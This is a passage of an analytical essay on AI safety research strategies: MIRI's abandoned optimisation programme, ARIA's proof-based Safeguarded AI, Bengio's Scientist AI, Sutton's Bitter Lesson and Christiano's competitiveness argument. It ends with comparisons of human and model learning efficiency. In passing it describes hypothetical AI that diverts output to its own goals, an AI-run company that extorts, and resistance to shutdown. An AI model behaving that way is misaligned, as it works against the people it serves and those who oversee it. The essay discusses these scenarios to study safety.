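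Dewey was also struck by how few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven professors, a graduate student, and its own advisers to review five of MIRI's papers. Their reactions suggested that the research would do little to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Dewey admitted that a lack of support can be misleading, because few philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he considered very good.

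Dewey estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build safe AI if little other safety research took place. He lowered this to about 10 per cent because he saw a more promising alternative, in which an AI learns to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He still favoured some funding because he thought a 10 per cent chance was worth pursuing and few others were likely to pay for the work.

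Nate Soares of MIRI replied that AIXI was a poor test because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He preferred to cite the basic theory of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes. As an example of a small early decision that did lasting harm, he gave the programming language C. In the early 1970s its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start, and the choice still causes security holes. The example supports thinking carefully about foundations, but C spread around the world despite the flaw, which suggests that better foundations alone don't win users.

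### MIRI's attempt to replace gradient descent

In 2017 MIRI began a more practical programme, based on ideas from Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein. Its researchers wrote software to test their intuitions and sought a new foundation for optimisation, the search for settings that make a system do well. They wanted it to be as widely applicable as gradient descent but much easier to understand and direct. MIRI said this did not mean beating machine learning on computational efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment, and it did not expect its algorithms to recognise pictures of cats any time soon. The programme therefore did not test whether current methods waste computation.

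MIRI used interval arithmetic to illustrate what this approach might achieve. In interval arithmetic, a computer calculates with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number. If the side of a square is between 1.9 and 2.1 metres, its area is between 3.61 and 4.41 square metres. Working out both limits takes more computation than multiplying 2 by 2, but the user knows how wrong the answer could be. A safer kind of optimisation might likewise need more computation but provide stronger guarantees.

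MIRI feared, however, that its discoveries might be more like probability theory, which cannot classify a picture on its own but helped researchers invent machine learning. A theory meant for safety could then speed up dangerous AI. Partly for this reason, MIRI decided to keep most of its results private. It found that its researchers had been avoiding ideas that might make AI more capable, and that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. It accepted that secrecy would reduce outside criticism and make it harder to attract collaborators.

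In its report for the year, MIRI (2020) announced a change of course. Soares, by then executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. This was partly because progress was too slow, given how soon they thought general AI might arrive. Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was inherently too hard or the theory was flawed, but he still had some hope for the underlying theory. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the research.

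The failure is only weak evidence about whether a principled route exists. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million on all its work in 2020, a small fraction of what one leading model costs to develop today. To use invented figures, an observer might have put the chance that a workable route exists at 20 per cent, and the chance that a small team would make obvious progress on it in three years at only 10 per cent. After the failure, that observer should still put the chance that a route exists at about 18 per cent. An observer who also started at 20 per cent, but gave the team a 70 per cent chance of success if a route existed, should drop to 7 per cent. The first observer's expectations seem more reasonable, since neural networks took decades to win general acceptance.

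The failure is stronger evidence that a principled approach will not be ready in time. The people who gave up were among those most inclined to believe in it, and slow progress was one of their reasons. Because the algorithms remain secret, outsiders cannot examine them to decide which of Soares's three explanations is right, and another team could spend years repeating the same mistakes.

### Proofs about systems that nobody fully understands

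Later proposals still aim for AI that can be checked, but they rely heavily on trained networks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by lead author David Dalrymple with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, describes a scheme that requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a proof or other quantitative evidence that an AI system meets the specification within the model. The system itself may be a neural network.

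Dalrymple developed this approach at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, Nora Ammann explains how AI agents could produce software and designs together with certificates that a small, trusted program can check.

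With a certificate, a short argument can cover more cases than testing could. Suppose a controller halves the error in a machine's temperature every second. Call the error x and define V = x². Each second V falls to a quarter of its previous value, so the temperature approaches its target from any starting point. A quantity that always falls like this is called a Lyapunov function. Finding one by hand may be infeasible for a power grid controlled by a neural network, but engineers can train another network to generate a candidate. The checker then tests whether the candidate falls everywhere it should. A wrong candidate fails the check, so nobody has to understand or trust the network that generated it.

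Such a proof is only as good as the model and the specification. If engineers build the model on the assumption that the thermometer works, the proof doesn't cover a broken one. Ammann accepts that, as machines take over the proving, these assumptions become the part people must check most carefully. Engineers can specify a safe temperature range exactly, but nobody has an equally exact description of harm to a person or a society.

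Formal proof has already protected real systems. In a US military research programme called HACMS, verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. The obstacle was the effort of proof, which grew too quickly with the size of the system. Ammann is betting that AI agents can now supply that effort. She estimates that some applications could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but gives no measured figure for how much the guarantees would add to a system's cost.

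The programme has come to rely more on mainstream AI as that AI has improved. ARIA originally set aside £18 million to adapt machine-learning models to its tools. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said a dedicated team no longer seemed worth funding because he expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities without it. ARIA moved the money into the tools. It also put less emphasis on its original hope that countries would agree to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", since timely agreement had become less likely. Dalrymple has since left his post and turned from formal verification towards moral realism as a basis for aligned AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*.

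ARIA's programme therefore builds on gradient descent instead of competing with it. It uses neural networks to write programs, find proofs and sometimes control machines, and surrounds the networks with parts that people understand. This abandons MIRI's goal of understanding the reasoner itself, but the proofs become easier to obtain as current methods improve.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to keep the trained network but remove its motive to deceive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One intended use was to help researchers build smarter AI more safely. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, bases the design on the principle that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome to another.

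Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the safety argument in detail. The system estimates the probability that a statement is true. During training, it has to distinguish the fact that somebody made a claim from the claim itself. For example, suppose a doctor writes that a drug works. Before reading this, the system gives the drug a 30 per cent chance of working. It also estimates that doctors would write such praise 80 per cent of the time if the drug worked and 40 per cent of the time if it did not. By the rules of probability, the chance that the drug works should rise to

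(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 46 per cent

A model that imitated the doctor would say that the drug works. The Scientist AI instead treats the doctor's words as evidence and tries to explain why the doctor said them. If it read a text in which somebody resists being shut down, it would likewise treat the resistance as a fact about that person, not as behaviour to copy. (The numbers in the doctor example are invented.)

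Training must also never reward the system for the effects of its answers. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not choose between versions based on what happened after release. Ordinary, auditable code handles any actions, and a guardrail withholds an answer if the system predicts that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much.

An imperfect system might still underestimate harm by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound this risk as follows:

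chance of a dangerous system ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group when randomly initialised systems are grouped by their loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous system would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, so the conclusion depends on whether R and C are small.

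For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail missed 100 dangerous turns in each user's conversation. If each miss independently had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 misses would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the errors of trained networks often share a cause. If one faulty generalisation made the system treat every calm conversation as safe, all 10,000 misses could occur together, and the chance would be closer to 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large, but could not by themselves certify that it is small.

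The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Scientist AI only partly solves the problem of opacity. It can write out the statements that support an answer and give each one a probability, but its quick judgements still come from a neural network, which could contain beliefs that never appear in those statements. Scientist AI is much closer to current methods than MIRI's project was, because it changes the data, the objective and the surrounding code but keeps a trained neural network at its core.

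LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This claim is about honesty and does not cover how much computation the system needs. As defined, the guardrail needs two further predictions for every answer, one of the harm if the system releases it and one of the harm if it does not. For harder questions, the system also averages over several possible explanations, and each one adds computation. The claims about accuracy hold in the limit of ample data and computation, and Bengio and colleagues leave both the experiments and an efficient way to approximate the ideal probabilities to future work.

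## The view that leaving the current methods would be costly

MIRI and Bengio were both prepared to use extra computation for safety. Defenders of current methods think that abandoning those methods would require a far greater sacrifice. A laboratory that gave up large trained networks would lose the approach that has gained most from cheaper computing. It would also lose chips, software and know-how that took years to accumulate, while its competitors kept theirs. Defenders don't have to believe that neural networks are the best possible design, but they expect the alternatives to arrive late and be weak when they do.

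### The Bitter Lesson

In the best-known argument on this side, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case almost the only way to improve a program is to give it human knowledge of its task. But the price of computation keeps falling exponentially. Over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform those that can't.

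To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a team spends five years writing expert knowledge into a program, which then performs as well as a plain program with ten times the computing power. If the price of computation halves every 18 months, a rival who simply waited those five years can match the team by buying ten times as much computation for the original price. But the team can buy cheaper computation too, and keep its tenfold advantage. Sutton's argument therefore also depends on the claim that built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it worse at using additional computation.

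He supports this with four cases. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game were dismayed, and objected that people did not play chess that way. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, after researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search. The winning Go programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, entrants who had built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to entrants who used statistical methods and much more computation. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and even more computation. In computer vision, researchers once programmed machines to look for edges or simple solid shapes, but neural networks have replaced those methods.

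Sutton concludes from this history that researchers should rely on search and learning, the two kinds of method that seem to improve without limit as computation grows. He also recommends that they stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other minds, because the world is endlessly complex, and build only methods that let a machine discover such things for itself.

The second recommendation counts against symbolic AI and any principled design that needs people to write down how good reasoning works. Neither recommendation counts against every rival of the current paradigm, since Chollet's program search is a form of search and Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm would be a form of learning. The history is also more mixed than the essay suggests. Sutton notes that the 1997 chess program had special hardware, so the case could also support Hooker's argument. He also grants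 that vision networks kept convolution, which is built-in knowledge about images. Fishman and Hancox-Li report that convolutional networks became competitive with transformers on large image datasets once researchers gave them some of the transformers' design improvements, so the built-in knowledge did no obvious harm in that case.

### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton does not see his essay as a justification for ever larger language models, though many people read it that way. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported on a lecture by Sutton and noted that he calls these models a "dead end" for superintelligence. In the abstract for his 2025 talk on OaK, in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), he complains that AI has largely lost its way since becoming a huge industry. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, he thinks developers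 put knowledge into current models at design time, whereas the lesson favours systems that discover it.

Sutton was more guarded in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models clearly use massive computation, but that they also rely on developers putting in a great deal of human knowledge. The models get better as developers add more of it, which feels like progress until there is no more internet data to add. Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to perform much better and to scale further. If they do, language models will be another example of the lesson, like the chess and speech programs that were built on human knowledge and then overtaken.

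Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers become psychologically attached to it. He also pointed out that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by doing without human knowledge. But AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, beat the world's best players before AlphaZero existed. Defenders of current methods need only claim that a system that starts from human knowledge will likewise reach general intelligence first, even if one that does without it later proves better.

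Sutton's deeper objection is that predicting text gives a model no goal in the world. Without a goal there is no right thing to say, so nothing that happens afterward can show the model it was wrong. Patel replied that a model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad evidently had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning, because a machine can work out the consequences of its assumptions, whereas in the physical world it has to learn what its actions do. His objection is therefore weakest for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and stronger for controlling robots or running a company.

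He told Patel that his lesson was an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70. He also said that the success of neural networks at language had surprised him.

### Why Christiano would follow the field

In 2016 Christiano pointed out that people might build "prosaic" AI, meaning general AI made with known methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He put the chance at more than 10 per cent and argued that this was enough to make prosaic AI the main subject of safety research. His argument does not depend on whether known methods are the best ones. His estimate was cautious by today's standards, since most people in the field now expect prosaic AI.

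One reason was that the work could begin at once. Christiano argued that starting before the details of the final system are known wastes only a limited amount of effort. If the most likely of several designs has a 25 per cent chance of being right, a researcher who works on it will on average get at least a quarter as much from each hour as one who knows the answer in advance. He also guessed that an hour of safety work is perhaps ten times as valuable if powerful AI arrives within 15 years, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. He thought AI that arrived that early would also be more likely to use known methods. Even if the final system used a different design, he expected it to share many techniques with the prosaic one.

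The other half of Christiano's case concerns competition. In *Scalable AI control* (2017), he proposed taking whatever AI works best as a benchmark and building an aligned counterpart, one that does what its users want. The counterpart should be nearly as efficient as the benchmark and stay so as the ingredients of AI improve. If nobody can build one, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment. Christiano imagined an automated company, run by a profit-maximising AI, that might outdo human firms at making cheap goods, lobbying and extortion. Everyone might agree to use only weaker systems that people can control, but each party would gain by cheating, and a few cheats could soon overtake the honest majority.

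Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* offers a simple model of why a user might choose an unsafe system. A system's output depends on its efficiency, and its safety is the share of that output the user keeps. With invented numbers, a perfectly safe system at 90 per cent efficiency gives its user 90 units. A fully efficient system that diverts 5 per cent of its output to its own goals gives the user 95, so a selfish user picks the unsafe system. If the safe system were only 10 per cent efficient, the user would get more from the fully efficient one even if it diverted 80 per cent of its output.

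Such choices compound, and Arbital estimates that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply the owner's share of influence by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade, depending on the assumed ordinary rate of growth. If the ordinary return is 10 per cent a year, a tenfold advantage raises it to 100 per cent, and money that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. The upper estimate is somewhat too high, because everyone else's money would grow 2.6-fold over the same decade, leaving a relative gain of about 400. Arbital concludes that society has a good chance of coping with a 10 per cent gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe systems, but probably not with a tenfold gap.

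According to Taylor's analysis of the debate, Christiano doubts that safety researchers could avoid the problem by inventing something better than the field has, because they are a small fraction of all AI researchers. MIRI's abandoned attempt to replace gradient descent is consistent with his doubt. Christiano would rather use the field's strengths. If an unsafe system is competent because gradient descent finds weights that score well, he wants a safe system that is competent for the same reason.

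This is good advice for a small group of safety researchers, but it gives no reason to expect LeCun or Silver to fail, since they have ample money and are trying to build the most capable system they can. If one of them succeeded, then under Christiano's rule, safety researchers should work on the new method. Taylor also saw a weakness in the strategy, which is that finding one good design may be far easier than finding a way to make any powerful design safe.

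### What a newcomer would have to pay

Chips and data centres look like the most expensive part of a switch. A rival method that consists mostly of matrix multiplication can run on existing machines, which a newcomer can rent. A method that can't would need a new chip, and Hooker's upper estimate of the cost of one is about 8 per cent of what AMI Labs has raised. A well-funded start-up could therefore afford the design, though filling data centres with the chip would cost much more. The start-up would pay for the design only once, but if the chip sells in small numbers, each one has to cover a larger share of that cost until the method becomes popular.

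The amount of new software an approach needs depends on how far it departs from current methods. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe the main deep-learning libraries as, in effect, engines for backpropagation. LeCun's world models can use these libraries as they are, but a network with a different learning rule needs new tools. Building them is also one-off work, and it probably takes less effort than it used to, because language models can now write much of the code.

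Skills are harder to replace, because a newcomer's staff would have to learn them by making their own mistakes. Fishman and Hancox-Li, who are mostly critical of the field's convergence on transformers, accept that it has benefits. Vision researchers can borrow techniques from papers on language. A community working on a different approach has fewer discoveries to borrow for as long as it stays small.

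Years of tuning also make the idea behind the leading method look better than it is. In metric learning, where a program learns to judge how similar two items are, researchers made very little progress in over a decade after accounting for growth in compute. New methods had beaten old ones largely because their inventors gave them more compute and tuned them more carefully. Any new method now has to compete with established ones that have had both advantages. Convolutional networks caught up with transformers, which shows that a closely related method can reuse existing tuning, but a method that shares little with neural networks would need most of that work done again.

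Some safety work would also have to start again. Sutton wants systems that keep learning on the job, and tests before release are less useful for such systems. He also told Patel about a danger that arises if an AI sends out copies of itself to learn and then merges what they bring back. Something in the new material could take over the original or destroy it. Christiano thought in 2016 that alignment proposals depended only weakly on details such as the architecture, so the ideas may carry over better than the test results.

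Whether the costs of switching are one-off or lasting matters more than their total. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spends $10 billion a year on running its AI, and that switching to another method would cost $4 billion for new tools, training and tests. If the new method is 20 per cent cheaper to run, the company recovers the money in two years. If it is 20 per cent more expensive, the company loses $2 billion every year, and switching would be a mistake even if it were free. A larger industry can recover a one-off cost more easily, so the size of current investment is a weaker barrier than it appears. But one-off costs take time to pay, and the leading method improves in the meantime.

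### How far behind would a rival be?

A simple model turns a handicap in compute into a delay. Suppose the effective compute of leading systems, which counts both arithmetic and better algorithms, grows g-fold a year. A rival needs k times as much compute for the same performance but otherwise grows at the same rate. With ln for the natural logarithm, it reaches each level of performance late by

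delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g

If better chips and higher spending multiply compute by 5 each year, and better algorithms multiply its effect by a further 3 (estimates of this second factor vary widely), then g is 15. A rival method that needs 100 times the compute is then ln 100 ÷ ln 15, or about 1.7 years, behind. The tenfold gap that Arbital describes as too large for society to handle amounts to about ten months, and the 10 per cent gap it describes as manageable amounts to about two weeks.

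These delays are short because the rival shares in all the growth. But the algorithmic savings are mostly improvements to neural networks, and a system built on other principles may not be able to use them. If it gets the growth in compute but none of the algorithmic savings, its handicap after t years is

100 × 3ᵗ

which comes to 24,300 after five years. The delay, measured by how long ago the leading systems were at the rival's present level, grows by about five months every year.

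The gap could widen further if investors never raise the rival's budget, because its compute would then grow only as chips get cheaper, by a factor of perhaps 1.5 a year. But a young method may have easier improvements left to find, so the table also includes a case in which the rival gets the full growth in compute and its own algorithms improve sixfold a year. The figures of 1.5 and 6 are invented.

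| The rival's yearly gains | Delay at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and shared algorithms (×15) | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| Compute only (×5) | 1.7 years | 3.7 years | 5.8 years |
| Cheaper chips only (×1.5) | 1.7 years | 6.0 years | 10.2 years |
| Compute and its own algorithms (×30) | 1.7 years | 0.4 years | 0.9 years ahead |

The size of the initial handicap therefore matters less than the rates of improvement that follow it. Any years of research needed before the rival works at all would add to the delay. A general slowdown would also make a given handicap last longer. If g fell to 3, the hundredfold handicap would delay the rival by 4.2 years even if all gains were shared.

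The model assumes that enough compute can make up for any weakness, but Sutton and Byrnes reject this for language models. If they are right that no amount of compute will turn a language model into a general intelligence, a rival that can become one is not meaningfully behind, even if it starts slowly.

### Wei Dai and the messy reasons

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency and decision theory, thought in 2017 that both MIRI and Christiano were too optimistic. He accepted that designs for efficient, aligned AI almost certainly exist among all possible minds, but he expected them to take far more time and resources to build than unaligned ones, for many messy reasons rather than a single deep one.

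Human values are complicated, so a system that serves them must contain something equally complicated, such as a human overseer or a procedure for working out what people would want on reflection. Developers have to design, program and maintain this part, and defend it against attackers, who could misdirect the whole system by misleading the overseer. Whenever developers improve the AI, they must also check that the new version keeps the old one's values. A system that only maximises paper clip production has a much simpler goal to protect.

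Dai's argument also undermines Christiano's hope of searching until he found either a competitive safe design or a fundamental reason why none could exist. Such a reason would help persuade developers that they had to coordinate. But if a safe design exists and is merely laborious to build, nobody will find a proof that it is impossible, and a proof about one approach would cover only a tiny part of the possibilities. Developers could end up with neither a competitive design nor a clear warning. Dai was comparing aligned with unaligned systems, not neural networks with their rivals, but his distinction applies there too. Even if Byrnes is right that a better algorithm exists, building a machine that uses it could be laborious.

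Dai gave no figures for the extra cost. When another critic expected a large one, Christiano asked how large, because he thought nobody had shown whether it would be 0.1, 10 or 1,000 per cent. He thought the important question was whether the cost of safety grows in proportion to the system's cost. If it does, an extra 20 per cent stays at 20 per cent however large the system becomes. If it grows only with the square root of the system's cost, safety adds 10 units to a system that costs 100, or 10 per cent, and 1,000 units to one that costs a million, or 0.1 per cent. Christiano guessed that the cost of safety would grow more slowly than the system's cost but found both possibilities plausible. Dai did not want Christiano or MIRI to stop their work, but he wanted others to pursue approaches that would still help if both failed.

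### Replies to the case for staying

If the current method can run on equipment that a company already owns and a new one needs equipment that it must buy, the current method has an advantage until the existing equipment wears out. Critics of the current paradigm can correctly argue that past spending on data centres is no reason to continue, since that money is gone whichever method the owners choose next. But the advantage comes from owning machines that still work, not from the money already spent on them.

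Current methods would lose their hardware advantage if a better method ran on the same chips. The companies that spent most on neural networks could then adopt it fastest, because they already have the data centres. Spiking networks and program search would benefit little from those data centres, because they run inefficiently on today's chips.

MIRI's researchers had a different response to the competitiveness argument. They hoped to build a limited AI just capable enough to stabilise the world situation, and then to use the time gained to decide what to do next. A design that is hopeless at most tasks could still succeed in this role, provided it is ready before a more capable and less safe system. The delay model makes that doubtful for a method with slow growth.

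Coordination could also make it easier for a safe system to compete. If the law keeps unsafe systems off the market, a safe one has to match only those that remain. Arbital suggests that if the efficiency gap is modest, action by the most efficient countries might be enough, without a global agreement. Even informal pressure could help, because engineers prefer to work on projects they think benefit people, which puts unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage. A single careful project with a long lead could also use an inefficient design without falling behind. At the growth rate assumed above, a six-month lead would make up for nearly a fourfold handicap in efficiency and a one-year lead for a fifteenfold one, but the project would use up its lead doing so.

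For large gaps these remedies look much weaker. Banning systems that are many times more efficient would be like nuclear disarmament, according to Arbital. Christiano noted that such rules are hard enough to enforce within one country, and that a country that held back its own industry might be overtaken by a less careful one. He thought researchers might seriously consider another way of building AI if they found very strong evidence that nobody can make prosaic AI safe, but probably not otherwise.

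## How efficiently people learn compared with current models

The possible savings from a different method depend on how much current training wastes, and people are the only other general learners available for comparison. By any count, people need far less language than models do. Whether they need less computation depends on an estimate of the brain's activity that is uncertain by a factor of ten thousand. They use much less energy than models to learn, but often more to answer a question afterwards.

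### Words heard and words read

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank estimated how many words people hear and read as they grow up. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five and about 200 million by twenty. A keen reader adds perhaps ten million a year, which could bring the total at twenty to 400 million. A child whose adults speak little may hear a tenth as much, roughly 6 million words by five and 30 million by twenty, but can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

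Frank compared these totals with models that had trained on 500 billion to a few trillion tokens, and found a gap of three to five factors of ten. The gap has since grown. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens come to about 25 trillion words, at three-quarters of a word per token. For a twenty-year-old who reads a lot and one who has heard little, the ratios are

25 trillion ÷ 400 million ≈ 60,000

25 trillion ÷ 30 million ≈ 800,000

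Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton, makes a similar estimate in his essay *The sample efficiency black hole*. At 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions that frontier models train on and calls the difference close to a millionfold.

These ratios show how much text developers used, which may be much more than a network needs for any particular skill. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* claims that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would take 92,000 years. At ten million words a year, that is roughly a trillion words. But ChatGPT also learned law, chemistry and programming from its text, and its developers didn't stop training it once its grammar was good enough.

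### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, an annual contest called BabyLM has tested what a language model can learn from a human amount of text. Entrants may use at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small. These limits are based on the assumption that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, according to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). At that rate, a child would take between about 17 months and five years to hear 10 million words, and at least 14 years to hear 100 million. The organisers supply a mix of speech to children, other dialogue, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants may assemble their own dataset.

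*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a further rule that lets a model go over its text repeatedly but limits the total, including repeats, to a billion words, or 100 million in Strict-Small. Earlier entrants had improved their results by repeating the text many more times, which no child does and which favoured teams with more computers.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Other tests cover comprehension and world knowledge. Since 2025 some have also measured how closely models resemble people, for example when forming the past tense of invented verbs.

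Small models do well at grammar. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of the first contest outscored Llama 2, a Meta model trained on about two trillion tokens, in the contest's own evaluation. In 2025 some entries came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, a grammar test. A neural network can therefore learn most of the grammar in that test from about as many words as a teenager has encountered, so the figure of 92,000 years is misleading.

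The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combined two exercises, predicting the next word and filling in blanks. It served as the standard to beat in the two text-only tracks in 2025. The best average scores on language tasks that year were:

| Track | Best new entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (100 million words) | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Strict-Small (10 million words) | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Interaction (feedback from a larger model) | 54.4 | 54.1 |
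| Multimodal (text and images) | 49.0 | 55.8 |

The best new Strict entry was a text diffusion model. The Strict-Small winner concentrated on the words that the model predicted least accurately. In the Interaction track, a small model completed stories and a larger one scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that new objectives and architectures work better than the more popular approach of ordering the text from easy to hard. But all these winners are neural networks trained by gradient descent, so the contest has hardly tested radical alternatives. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes a new track for 2026 that combines English, Dutch and Chinese.

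The models are much weaker beyond grammar, and they score below people on comprehension. In a prize-winning study from the 2025 workshop by Raha Askari and colleagues, models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the norms of conversation. The organisers also wanted to test whether models could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt (in-context learning), but found that this ability did not develop reliably from so little text. They cite earlier research in which the circuits behind it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is roughly five to ten times what Frank's keen reader has met by age twenty, much less than the 60,000-fold gap, although these circuits are only a first step towards flexible reasoning.

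### Counting the brain's operations

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating this. One method multiplies the number of signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons, each second by the number of operations needed to imitate each signal. If 10¹⁴ synapses each carry one signal a second, and each signal takes ten operations to imitate, the total is 10¹⁵ operations a second. Biologists do not know how much of a synapse's detail matters, so Carlsmith's range for this method runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough.

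Thirty years is about a billion (10⁹) seconds. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations and that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶, the most of any training run it lists. The last three columns below show how many thirty-year human lifetimes of computation went into each model.

| Brain's operations per second | In thirty years | DeepSeek-V4 (about 10²⁵) | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
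|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10 | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 |

In the bottom row, GPT-4 learned with a fifth of the computation that a person uses. In the top row, Grok 4 used as much as the population of a small city, and Byrnes's guess that 2 × 10²² operations could train a human-level system looks about right for a brain-like learner. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* discusses a brain estimate far above Carlsmith's range, the 10²¹ operations a second proposed by machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers. Thirty years at that rate would be 10³⁰ operations, far more than any existing model has used. The estimates vary too much to establish that current training is wasteful, though Carlsmith's middle estimate suggests that it is.

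The choice of model changes the result too. DeepSeek-V4's pretraining took a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute, and the model was only months behind the best. But *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares three companies whose final training runs used less than a quarter of their research compute. Counting failed experiments would multiply their totals by at least four. Anyone who counts those should arguably also count evolution's failed experiments.

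### Can a bigger network make up for less data?

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has written at length on the brain's efficiency, thinks the data gap is partly a result of developers' choices. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he points out that the same compute can train a network as large as the brain on one lifetime of experience, or a network a hundredth of the size on far more data. Developers prefer smaller networks because they are cheaper to run, and have had plenty of text to train them. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, whereas Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters.

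Patel replies that size cannot make up the difference. He uses the scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study:

loss = floor + a ÷ parameters⁰·³⁴ + b ÷ data⁰·²⁸

If developers divide their compute between size and data in the best way, the term for size is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or 82 per cent, of the term for data. An infinitely large network would get rid of the size term. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without making the loss any worse, which means the data could shrink by a factor of

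1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. Dividing the smallest gap above, 60,000, by 8.5 still leaves a gap of about 7,000. He concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The calculation is sound for the recipe that the Chinchilla study measured, which used fresh text, but researchers have other ways to get more out of scarce data. The calculation also assumes that the same curve holds for networks far larger than anyone has trained.

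BabyLM does not settle the matter, because its models are tiny. The organisers' GPT-BERT baseline for the Strict track has 120 million parameters and processes about 1.6 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes about 10¹⁸ operations. That is a millionth of Carlsmith's middle figure for thirty years of brain activity. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the contest limits the number of words and of passes through the text, but not the number of operations, so entrants could use far more compute if they could afford it. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that entries with more compute did much better in 2024. In 2025, after the contest capped the number of passes, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between compute and performance in the two text-only tracks.

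### Energy for learning and for answering

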